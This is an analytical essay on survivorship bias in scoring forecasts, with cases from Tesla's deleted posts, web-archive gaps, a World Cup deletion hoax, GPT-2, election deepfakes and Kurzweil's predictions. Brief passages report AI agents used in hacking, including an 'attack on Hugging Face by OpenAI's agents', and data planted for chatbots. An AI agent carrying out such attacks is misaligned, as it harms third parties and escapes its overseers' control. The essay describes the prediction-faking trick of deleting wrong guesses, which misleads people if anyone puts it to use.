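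Everything said about the motive is inference, since none of these articles cites a document or a witness from inside Tesla. Futurism asked whether Tesla wanted to get rid of evidence that it had promised free upgrades, and quoted a Reddit user who could see no reason to delete a blog except to hide something. Rogelberg mentioned a class action over self-driving claims but also pointed to politics. Musk had just endorsed Donald Trump and softened his views on oil and gas, and the deleted posts included his 2006 "Secret Master Plan", which argued for leaving fossil fuels behind. These explanations concern different posts, and the deletion is consistent with both of them, as well as with a web team wanting a tidier site.

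Tesla deleted all its old blog posts, which is some evidence that it wasn't singling out failures. The 2006 plan was to sell an expensive sports car and use the money to develop cheaper electric cars, which is roughly what Tesla went on to do. So the company removed at least one success along with its best-known failure. But a company that wanted to get rid of one awkward post would attract less suspicion by deleting all the old ones. Yudkowsky also disowned everything he wrote before a certain date, but he posted notices to tell readers so, and Tesla did not.

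Electrek reported in 2024 that Tesla's whole early blog was gone, but the site's articles from 2025 and 2026 mention only the self-driving post. Someone who read only the later articles would think that Tesla had deleted a single failed forecast.

### New wording and old contracts

In October 2025 Tesla told shareholders that every car it delivered was "designed for autonomy". Electrek's *Tesla changes ‘all cars have self-driving hardware’ wording as HW3 lawsuits loom* contrasts this with the firmer promise of 2016 and suggests that the company wanted to limit what it owed to future buyers. That may be right, though Electrek infers it from the timing. The change doesn't harm a track record, because the weaker statement is in a new document and the 2016 promise is left as it was.

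Changing an old document would be much more serious. In June 2026 Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* reported that Tesla had changed purchase agreements from 2016 to early 2024. Tesla sold the package in those years as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and added "supervised" to the name only in March 2024. Oliver Abcarius, who bought the package in August 2019, said that Tesla had since added the word to his documents and that the link to his agreement no longer worked. The agreement for his wife's 2020 car, which included the package, wouldn't open either, though every other document on both accounts did. Electrek says it confirmed the problem with other owners but doesn't name them. Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* is more careful and attributes the claims to the owners.

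The evidence that some agreements became unreachable is fairly good. Abcarius could see the dead links himself, and a general fault in Tesla's system would not easily explain why only the agreements for this package were affected. The evidence that Tesla altered the text is weaker, because proving it requires comparing the old wording with the new, and Abcarius could no longer open the document. Tesla may have renamed the product throughout his account without rewriting the agreement he signed. Electrek is also not a neutral observer, since it accuses Tesla and Musk of retaliating against it for earlier reporting. An owner who saved a copy in 2019 could show whether the text was changed.

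### Why the 2016 post survived

The blog post is much better preserved than the contracts. Besides the archived page and CleanTechnica's reprint, The Auto Channel's website has a copy, Tesla (2016). *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) covered the announcement in *Fortune* within hours. Lawyers have since quoted Tesla's website in their complaints, so its wording is also in court files.

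A few copies make a large difference. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 had gone ten years later. If a forecast exists on one such page, it has a 38% chance of being lost in a decade. If it exists on five, and they disappear independently, the chance of losing all five is:

0.38^5 = 0.008

That is less than 1%. Real copies aren't fully independent, since one publisher may own several sites, but the figure shows why deleting the original of a famous statement achieves so little.

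Electrek's writers noticed within a day that Tesla's post was missing because they remembered it and had been citing it for years. An engineer might also have predicted, correctly, in a comment under a news article in October 2016 that the computer in the new Teslas would be too weak. If the only copy of that comment disappeared, nobody would report the loss, because nobody would know it had existed. A scorer who found only Tesla's wrong forecast would then conclude that everyone in 2016 had overestimated the hardware.

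Copies can prove what Tesla published but not who read it, and who read it has mattered more in court. A federal judge in California had let owners sue as a group because thousands of them had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website, according to *特斯拉全自駕集體訴訟 遭上訴法院駁回* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court reversed this decision because the owners had no proof that every one of them had seen the statement (Chiem 2026, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The court did not decide whether the statement was false advertising. Two weeks later the owners asked the full court to review the reversal (Chiem 2026, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

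### How fast ordinary pages disappear

Pew, an American research organisation, drew its sample of just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a service that saves periodic snapshots of the web. It took about 90,000 pages from each year from 2013 to 2023 and checked in October 2023 which still existed. It also collected nearly five million public posts on Twitter (now X) as people wrote them, from 8 March to 27 April 2023, and checked them every day until 15 June.

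| Sample | Time since collection | No longer accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from 2013 | About ten years | 38% |
| Web pages from 2021 | About two years | About 20% |
| Web pages from 2023 | Less than a year | 8% |
| All web pages, 2013 to 2023 | Up to ten years | 25% |
| Tweets | 7 to 14 weeks | 18% |

Pages seem to be at most risk when they are new. After ten years 38% were gone, but the figure would have been 67% if a fifth of the remaining pages had disappeared every two years. The same seems to be true of tweets, since half of those that vanished while Pew was tracking them were gone within six days of being posted.

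The figures for lost web pages are probably too low. A snapshot from 2013 includes pages from 2005 that had already survived for eight years, while pages that appeared and disappeared between snapshots were never in the sample. Pew also counted a page as lost only if it returned one of nine error codes showing that the page or its server no longer existed, so a page whose owner had completely rewritten it would count as surviving.

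Links also decay, which can make it harder to trace a forecast to its source. Pew found that 54% of English-language Wikipedia pages had at least one dead reference link, although only 11% of all reference links were dead. On news websites, 23% of pages had a broken link, and broken links were no less common on popular sites than on obscure ones.

None of this shows that wrong forecasts disappear faster than right ones. Pew did not look at forecasts separately or check whether they were right. Suppose a scorer knows that someone made 100 forecasts in 2013 and finds 62 still online, 31 of them right. If the losses had nothing to do with accuracy, the forecaster's hit rate was about 50%. But it could have been anywhere from 31%, if all 38 missing forecasts were wrong, to 69%, if they were all right.

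How pages disappear hints at the direction of the bias. Of the 25% of pages that Pew could no longer reach, nine percentage points came from websites that had closed altogether. Closing a site removes its right and wrong forecasts alike, but sites with wrong forecasts may close more often. A start-up that promises a robot housekeeper by 2020 and fails will probably let its website lapse, so its forecast disappears because it was wrong. The other 16 points were single pages missing from sites that still worked, where somebody could have chosen what to remove.

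Of the tweets that vanished from Pew's sample, 60% did so because the whole account had been closed, suspended or made private, so people had individually deleted only about 7% of all the tweets. If half of 100 forecasts on Twitter were right, and the seven that people individually deleted were all wrong, the hit rate of the other 93 would be 54% instead of 50%. Most of the deletions can't have been a reaction to failure, because they came within days, when hardly any forecast about AI has an outcome. People who delete a forecast because it failed will usually do so months or years later, after Pew had stopped checking. Measuring those deletions would take a study like Pew's that collected only forecasts and followed them until they resolved.

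In Pew's data, the tweets that vanished tended to come from newer accounts with few followers, and more than half of the tweets from accounts that still had the default profile picture were gone by the end. A record of old tweets will therefore overrepresent forecasts by established people. Whether that raises or lowers the hit rate depends on whether established people forecast better than unknown ones, which these data don't show.

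### What web archives save

The archived copy of Tesla's post comes from the Wayback Machine, which the American non-profit Internet Archive runs at archive.org. Its software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and anyone can submit a particular page. This works well for public pages that many others link to, but badly for pages with few links to them, pages that a script assembles only when a reader scrolls or clicks, and anything behind a login. The archive could therefore save Tesla's blog but not Abcarius's purchase agreement. Website owners can also ask the archive to exclude their pages.

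Even for public pages, an archive saves only what is there on the days it visits. If it visits once every 30 days and someone posts a forecast and deletes it six days later, the chance that the archive saves the forecast is 6 in 30, or 20%. If two archived copies have different wording, someone changed the page between those dates, but the copies don't show on which day or how many other versions there were. The archive has no record of changes made before its first copy, which is the difficulty with Yudkowsky's 1996 essay.

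### Forecasting sites that closed

Forecasts on a specialised website are especially easy to lose because a single operator holds all of them. Arbital, a site for explaining mathematics and AI safety that Yudkowsky helped to start, let users attach their own probabilities to claims. It failed to attract enough writers, and its pages later moved to LessWrong. Before the move, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, collected the numerical AI predictions that he knew MIRI's leaders had made on Arbital. He asked readers to tell him about any he had missed, so the list may have been incomplete. He also warned that such numbers often change from one day to the next. If so, a scorer who treats a saved probability as someone's settled view will read too much into it.

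PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, was a simpler site where people entered a prediction with a probability and later marked whether it had come true. A newer site, Fatebook, built a tool that lets people transfer their old PredictionBook forecasts. The tool transfers a person's bad forecasts along with the good ones, so each transferred record should be fair. But people choose whether to use it, and those who did well may be more eager to keep their records than those who did badly. Suppose 50 users had good records and 50 had poor ones. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second transferred theirs, three quarters of the transferred records would be good.

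Intrade, an Irish website where people bet on future events, stopped trading in March 2013. The price of a bet served as a forecast, since a contract trading at 70% of its payout implied a probability of about 70%. Prices changed as people traded, so an archived page preserves only the price when the page was saved. The contracts on the 2012 American presidential election are well documented because economists obtained and studied the individual trades. Contracts that attracted a few dozen bets did not get this attention, and the same difference in attention separates Tesla's post from the engineer's comment.

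### The account that foretold the World Cup final

Tesla's deletion removed good and bad forecasts together, and Pew's figures don't distinguish between them. A hoax from July 2014 shows what happens when someone deletes only the wrong ones. Germany had just beaten Argentina 1–0 in the football World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. People then found a Twitter account that claimed to expose corruption at FIFA, the sport's governing body. IBTimes' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014) describes five of its tweets, written hours before the match, four of which correctly described the result. The account gained more than 45,000 followers, many of whom thought somebody must have fixed the match.

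The owner had tweeted many possible outcomes beforehand and deleted the ones that didn't happen. People found out because someone had taken screenshots while the wrong tweets were still up. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, mentions a safer method that another sports website had explained: making all the guesses on a locked account, deleting the wrong ones after the match, and only then unlocking the account.

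The trick resembles the stock-tip letters but takes much less work. The swindler had to write to 32,000 people because he couldn't take back a letter, whereas a hoaxer who can delete tweets needs only one account. Covering every combination of ten scorelines, four periods of play and 28 players would take 10 × 4 × 28 = 1,120 tweets. If he instead tweets about the scoreline, the period and the scorer separately, he needs only 10 + 4 + 28 = 42, and the three he doesn't delete will look like one very detailed prediction.

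The dates on the surviving tweets were genuine, and many people took them as proof. A timestamp shows that a forecast came before the event, but not how many other forecasts its author made. Someone could do the same with AI by tweeting a prediction of a product launch for each of the next 12 months and deleting the 11 that turn out to be wrong. The wrong tweets would have to stay up, or stay locked, for up to a year, rather than the two hours of a football match. If the account is public, other people could save the tweets in that time, but they probably will only if the author is already well known.

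## Feared and hoped-for developments that did not come

Many warnings and promises about AI are never clearly tested, unlike the World Cup hoaxer's tweets, which he had to delete because the final whistle showed everyone they were wrong. People fear a flood of fake news, or expect a profession to disappear, and then little happens. These are false alarms like Finley's, but few people go back to count them.

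### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists what people might do with such a model: write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The list gives no dates or probabilities. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that other researchers could build the same thing. The announcement was therefore a warning rather than a forecast. On 15 February Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted mostly with scorn, and that many said the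 model was nothing special.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) said that misuse of the August version, which had 774 million parameters, could still change the plan to release the full model. OpenAI kept to the plan and released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that in nine months the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

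OpenAI's finding that it had noticed no misuse of GPT-2 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Before the full model's release, the public had only the smaller versions, so nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have misused the full one. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know of every threat, and machine-written text is hard to spot. Suppose one article in 100 comes from GPT-2, and a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of human articles. Among 10,000 articles, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged articles will be human-written. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that misuse had occurred, and a 30% chance that OpenAI would notice it if it had, should lower the first estimate only to 41% after learning that OpenAI noticed none.

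OpenAI's 2019 fears look more accurate if they apply to language models in general, since people did eventually use better models for some of what it had imagined. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda operations that had used its later models, for instance to write posts and comments. It added that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

### The deepfake elections of 2024

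Nearly half the world's population could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people feared that deepfakes (realistic images, sound or video fabricated with AI) would mislead voters. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was making it worse. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects stronger statements, including a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. Those researchers were expressing concern rather than making a forecast, so no election result could show that they were wrong to worry.

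Other warnings were just as hard to score. In spring 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said that deepfakes "could" be used to fake endorsements before the general election, according to The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says*. The same study found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. The computer scientist Hany Farid came closest to a forecast. In August 2024, in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, he wrote that such misinformation "will definitely impact" the American vote, but that nobody knew how much. Because he gave no size for the effect, a single voter swayed by a deepfake would be enough to make him right.

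In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined every case in *WIRED*'s worldwide list of election deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political ones. They estimated that each deceptive case would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to produce without AI. They also cite an American count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI fakes.

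The Alan Turing Institute counted only confirmed cases of AI-generated content that had gone viral, and found 16 in the British campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). For the American election it reported much higher but "still relatively moderate" volumes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), which gives no figure. Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the institute, told Parliament in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 election result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). His two main reasons were that there was little AI disinformation compared with other kinds and that the people who saw it often agreed with it already.

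Other groups got different totals. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) recount that a team at New York University found 71 examples, and that a team at Purdue University, which also counted posts by ordinary users, found almost 500 going back to 2017. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from an international panel of researchers, covers 215 incidents in 50 countries.

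| Count | Cases | Where they came from | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 | *WIRED*'s list of known uses | Fakes that nobody exposed |
| Turing Institute, Britain and Europe | 16 and 11 | Public reports of viral cases | Fakes in private messages or with small audiences |
| Brennen and colleagues | 71 | Advertising archives, research and submissions | Unlabelled adverts, and uses that campaigns kept quiet |
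| IPIE | 215 | Media reports | Whatever the media overlooked |

The New York team had to look through political adverts by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because Meta and Google left the label out of the data that researchers can search. The team also asked political consultants for examples but got very few. It suspects that consultants didn't want to admit using a technology that voters dislike.

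A deepfake that fools everyone won't appear in any of these counts. If *WIRED*'s list included every open use of AI but only a quarter of the deceptive political ones, there would have been 140 deceptive cases instead of 35, and the share without intent to deceive would have been 22%, not about half. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that many entries may be missing.

Their more important conclusion is that AI fakes had much less impact than people feared, and this doesn't depend on the exact number. To swing a national election, a fake has to reach a great many people, and one of them will probably notice that it's fake. Persuasion is also difficult. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. But Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that there would be no wave of AI misinformation,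 and Simon had been publicly sceptical too, so they were evaluating their own forecasts.

Brennen and colleagues argue that there is too little data to justify either alarm or reassurance. That seems too cautious for national results but reasonable for local races, where fewer journalists and fact-checkers are watching. The counts are also a poor measure of other kinds of harm. Stockwell reports that people made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, and that one real candidate received abuse because of rumours that he was AI-generated.

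### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a much clearer forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training radiologists immediately. He allowed that it might take ten years, so the deadline was November 2021, or November 2026 at the latest.

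Radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

These figures are stronger evidence against his advice than against his forecast. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, not that hospitals would dismiss them. In January 2020 a team from Google reported in *Nature* that its system had read mammograms more accurately than each of six radiologists in a test. He was therefore arguably right about one kind of image, almost two years before his deadline. But radiologists read many kinds of image, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and no system could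 do all of that in 2021. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys similarly gave much later dates for the automation of whole occupations than for tasks.

In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original statement, which survives on video, did not include that limit. A fair scorer would probably mark the five-year forecast wrong and note that it came true for some images.

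### A winter and a wall

Sceptics have also raised false alarms. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a blog post called "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way". An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse, as they did in the mid-1970s and late 1980s. Piekniewski pointed to the troubles of self-driving cars and argued that deep learning was not living up to its promises. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to predict precisely.

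Two weeks later OpenAI published the first GPT model, and a boom followed instead of a collapse. Piekniewski was right to doubt the promises then being made about self-driving cars, including Tesla's. His larger forecast failed if "well on its way" meant within the next few years, but he gave no date, so a funding collapse in 2035 could still be counted as confirming it.

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. He began with Hinton's forecast about radiologists and pointed out that not one had been replaced. He argued that larger models would not fix deep learning's problems with truth and reasoning, and that researchers should combine deep learning with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules.

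"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay by Gary Marcus, appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In 2025, AI achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Readers who took the title to mean that progress was about to stop were badly misled. Marcus has replied that he meant particular weaknesses, and language models do still produce falsehoods that sound very confident. Both sides can cite the essay in their favour because he didn't specify a test that the models would fail or how long they would keep failing it.

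### Why nobody reports a non-event

When something fails to happen, there is no particular day on which a newspaper would report it. An undated warning is therefore forgotten unless an opponent wants to use it. The 2024 elections were an exception because people knew from the polling dates when to look, and at least half a dozen teams did. Hinton's forecast also had a time limit, of five years, and Marcus went back to it because it suited his argument.

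Most warnings also come without a probability. "Could" can mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so a scorer can't calculate a Brier score or even decide whether a year without the harm was a surprise. Leaving such warnings out makes people who issue many of them look better than they should, while counting each one as a prediction that the harm would happen makes them look worse.

Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter, collects failed fears by reprinting old newspaper articles in which people panic about the bicycle, the radio or the Walkman. Its editors look for fears that now seem foolish, so a reader may conclude that every fear of a new technology is foolish. A collection of failed fears would leave out the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson's correct warning in 1925 that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public.

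Kapoor and Narayanan list fears about misinformation from GPT-2 in 2019, Meta's LLaMA language model in 2023 and photo-editing tools on phones in 2024. They add that worries about retouched photographs led to a 1912 US Senate bill that would have made it a crime to edit pictures of people without their consent. In their judgement, none of these fears came true. The same essay calls sexual images made without consent a real danger of AI. That fear did come true, but it isn't on their list, which covers only political misinformation.

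Enthusiasts keep the opposite list, of sceptics who were wrong about AI. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else. Piekniewski and Marcus also fit on such a list, which leaves out sceptics who were right, such as Shannon, Pierce and anyone who told Hinton in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists. Marcus was right about radiologists in his first paragraph, but someone collecting refuted sceptics will copy down his title, which was wrong on the usual reading.

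### When a quiet year counts against a warning

A warning can prevent the harm it describes, so the absence of that harm does not show that the warning was wrong. People took precautions before the 2024 elections. The US communications regulator fined a man $6 million for a robocall that used a cloned version of President Biden's voice. Aspen Digital's *First AI Elections* describes a year of preparing organisations for whatever might come, and concludes that the worst did not happen, "at least, not at scale". Platforms also made commitments on election safety, which an expert quoted in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) wants them to renew.

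*Generative Propaganda* (2025) provides the best evidence that such pressure worked. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, to limit the legal and reputational risks. But voters' dislike of AI may also lead some creators to hide their use of it, as the New York team suspected the consultants of doing. The same pressure could therefore have reduced both the number of deceptive fakes and the share that researchers found.

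Anyone whose warning did not come true can claim to have prevented the harm, so it helps to look at cases where precautions were weak or had ended. OpenAI stopped withholding GPT-2 in November 2019, and no wave of misuse is known to have followed, which suggests that the danger from that model was small. In Bangladesh, where American fines presumably deterred no one, cheap fakes were still more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. Prevention may explain part of why the feared harm did not come in 2024, but probably not most of it.

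A quiet year also says little about a warning that gave the harm a low probability. If someone puts the chance of a disaster at 5% a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is:

0.95^10 = 0.60

If a harm has an independent 5% chance of occurring each year, it would take 59 years for the chance that it never occurs to fall below 5%. Many such warnings are easier to test together. If a group issues 60 independent warnings for the same year, each with a probability of 5%, about three of the harms should occur, and the chance that none does is just under 5%. A single year without any of them would cast doubt on the group's figures, but only if the group had written down all 60 warnings with their probabilities.

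Some feared developments arrive later than forecast. The Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, describes newer threats in the elections of 2025, including attempts to keep voters at home, more sophisticated disinformation and the planting of false data for chatbots to pick up. The Irish Times article *‘Really scary territory’* (2025) cites officials and experts who said AI had begun to affect election results. One of its examples is Romania, where in December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. It is unclear how much AI contributed, but the case is a reason not to call 2024 entirely quiet.

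Later events can't change whether a forecast about 2024 was correct, but they can count for or against a general warning that AI will damage elections, which remains unresolved. People who issued such warnings tend to switch from the dated version to the general one once the date has passed.

### A list of harms from 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. (Garfinkel was one of them. Brundage and co-authors Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write the announcement of GPT-2 a year later.) The fears in the report were not selected with hindsight, because it was written before anyone knew which would come true. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, which means by early 2023.

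The report covers attacks on computers, such as automated phishing; physical attacks, such as the use of drones as weapons; and political manipulation, such as realistic fake videos of politicians and disinformation tailored to each reader. In one of its invented scenarios, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins the other robots in a finance ministry and cleans for a while before killing the minister.

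Nobody seems to have published a retrospective that checks these items one by one, but some are easy to judge. In March 2022 hackers put out a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, which matches the report's description, except that it was crude and few people believed it. No cleaning robot is known to have assassinated anyone. Hacking carried out mostly by AI came late. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool that September to carry out most of a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed in July 2026.

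Even a full check would not show whether the authors had worried too much, because they called these attacks plausible without giving probabilities. If "plausible" meant a 5% chance, about one of 20 such harms should have occurred by 2023, and if it meant 50%, about ten.

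## Ways to rebuild or protect the full list of forecasts

Unlike most warnings, those in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI are all in a single document, so anyone who checks them can start from the complete list. Several other methods recover missing forecasts or stop them from going missing. As discussed earlier, web archives restore some deleted pages, and survival analysis makes use of questions that are still open. The other methods vary in how much a scorer has to know about the forecasts she can't see.

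### Scoring every forecast in a book

A scorer can pick a document before checking how its forecasts turned out. She then copies out every statement about the future, sets grading rules, and has people with no stake in the result apply them. This corrects for selective quotation, but it can't recover forecasts the author made elsewhere or decided to leave out.

The best-studied case is Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his mistakes. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. So he graded all 147 predictions he counted for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (mostly things he thought were only a few years away), 17 partially correct and three wrong.

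Stuart Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) gives the results for nine volunteers he recruited himself and a second group from Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages. The table counts "weakly true" and "essentially correct" as right.

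| Year predicted | Graders | What they graded | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 127 (86%) | 20 (14%), including 17 "partially correct" | none |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 statements, 531 grades | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements, 204 grades | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 statements, 3,078 grades | 24% | 67% | 10% |

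(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Kurzweil graded 86% of his predictions correct and the nine volunteers graded 42% correct, but they worked from different lists. Armstrong's list, which the volunteers used, has 25 more items than Kurzweil's. Even if all 25 were wrong, Kurzweil's own grades would still give 127 correct out of 172, or 74%. So at least 32 of the 44 points between the two scores come from differences in grading, provided that Armstrong's list includes everything Kurzweil counted, which nobody seems to have checked.

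Kurzweil's score changed with the choice of sentences even when he did the grading himself both times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he also counted 108 predictions in the book and graded 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together. The longer count has 39 more predictions but only 25 more successes, so his score is eight points lower. Splitting a sentence can also raise a score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, for one right out of two. Someone who treated the passage as a single prediction would have marked it wrong.

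The two groups of volunteers show the effect of the grader more directly, because their results were 12 points apart even though they had almost the same statements and instructions. Armstrong had earlier graded ten random passages himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who graded the same ten accepted only one or two, because he rejected any passage that contained an error.

Kurzweil gave himself the benefit of the doubt. He marked as true his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, so he could say that most portable computers had no keyboard. Armstrong told his volunteers to give no credit for ambiguity and to ask whether someone who believed a prediction in 1999 could have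 profited from it. But he allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011, so a strict deadline doesn't explain the lower score.

Outside graders make mistakes too. Some of the volunteers may not have known about products that existed but few people owned, such as the displays Kurzweil cites that project an image onto the eye. One of Armstrong's readers proposed testing whether graders are too lenient by showing half of them each prediction with its meaning reversed. If 60% of one half agree that wireless keyboards are common and 60% of the other half agree that they aren't, the graders are accepting whatever they are given. Armstrong doesn't seem to have tried this.

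In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu did a third grading and gave Kurzweil 7%. His figure can't be compared directly with the others because both the grader and the predictions were different. He used a Wikipedia list that a magazine article had cited in Kurzweil's favour. Luu also thinks "weakly true" should count as false, and he criticises Karnofsky for counting it as right when Karnofsky judged Kurzweil's record to be somewhere between mediocre and fine. Counting "weakly true" as false is enough on its own to lower Kurzweil's score for 2019 from 24% to 12%.

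None of these figures is a definitive hit rate for Kurzweil. The volunteers' grades are more credible than his own because the volunteers had less reason to be generous. Even if every undecided grade for 2009 became a "true", the nine volunteers' hit rate for him would be 54%. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", since many of the predictions were specific and far from obvious in 1999.

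A scorer with a complete list still doesn't know how hard the forecasts were. Armstrong's volunteers, for example, gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that the existence of a human underclass would still be an issue. Many of the predictions also depend on one another, so a single error about the speed of computers can produce dozens of failures. Old forecasts often include no probability to score, and sometimes there is no way to find out whether they were right. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

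Studying famous predictions can also skew the sample, because a prediction may have become famous for being strikingly right or wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's book. Luu tried to avoid this problem by taking his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Of those who had made enough clear predictions to score, the most accurate got 10% right. For comparison, he had to pick some accurate forecasters from memory, which he says risks survivorship bias. A full count matters because, as he points out, a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480.

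### Fixing the questions in advance

If organisers write the questions before collecting forecasts, scorers avoid most arguments about what counts as a prediction. The organisers also set deadlines and rules for deciding each answer, choose the forecasters, store every reply and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

One person can keep a full list of forecasts alone. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first annual review of a list that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on 1 January 2018. The list covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) explains the three forms his entries take: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The last two are reverse predictions, which collectors tend to overlook, but Brooks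 lists them in the same table as the others. However, he chose the events himself and grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did.

A complete record can also be impressive because of which questions the forecaster chose. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. The terms were precise, and Luu finds nothing wrong with the count. Luu thinks Caplan does well mainly by waiting for people to make rash claims and betting against them. That takes good judgement, but it is weak evidence of how Caplan would do on questions that somebody else picked.

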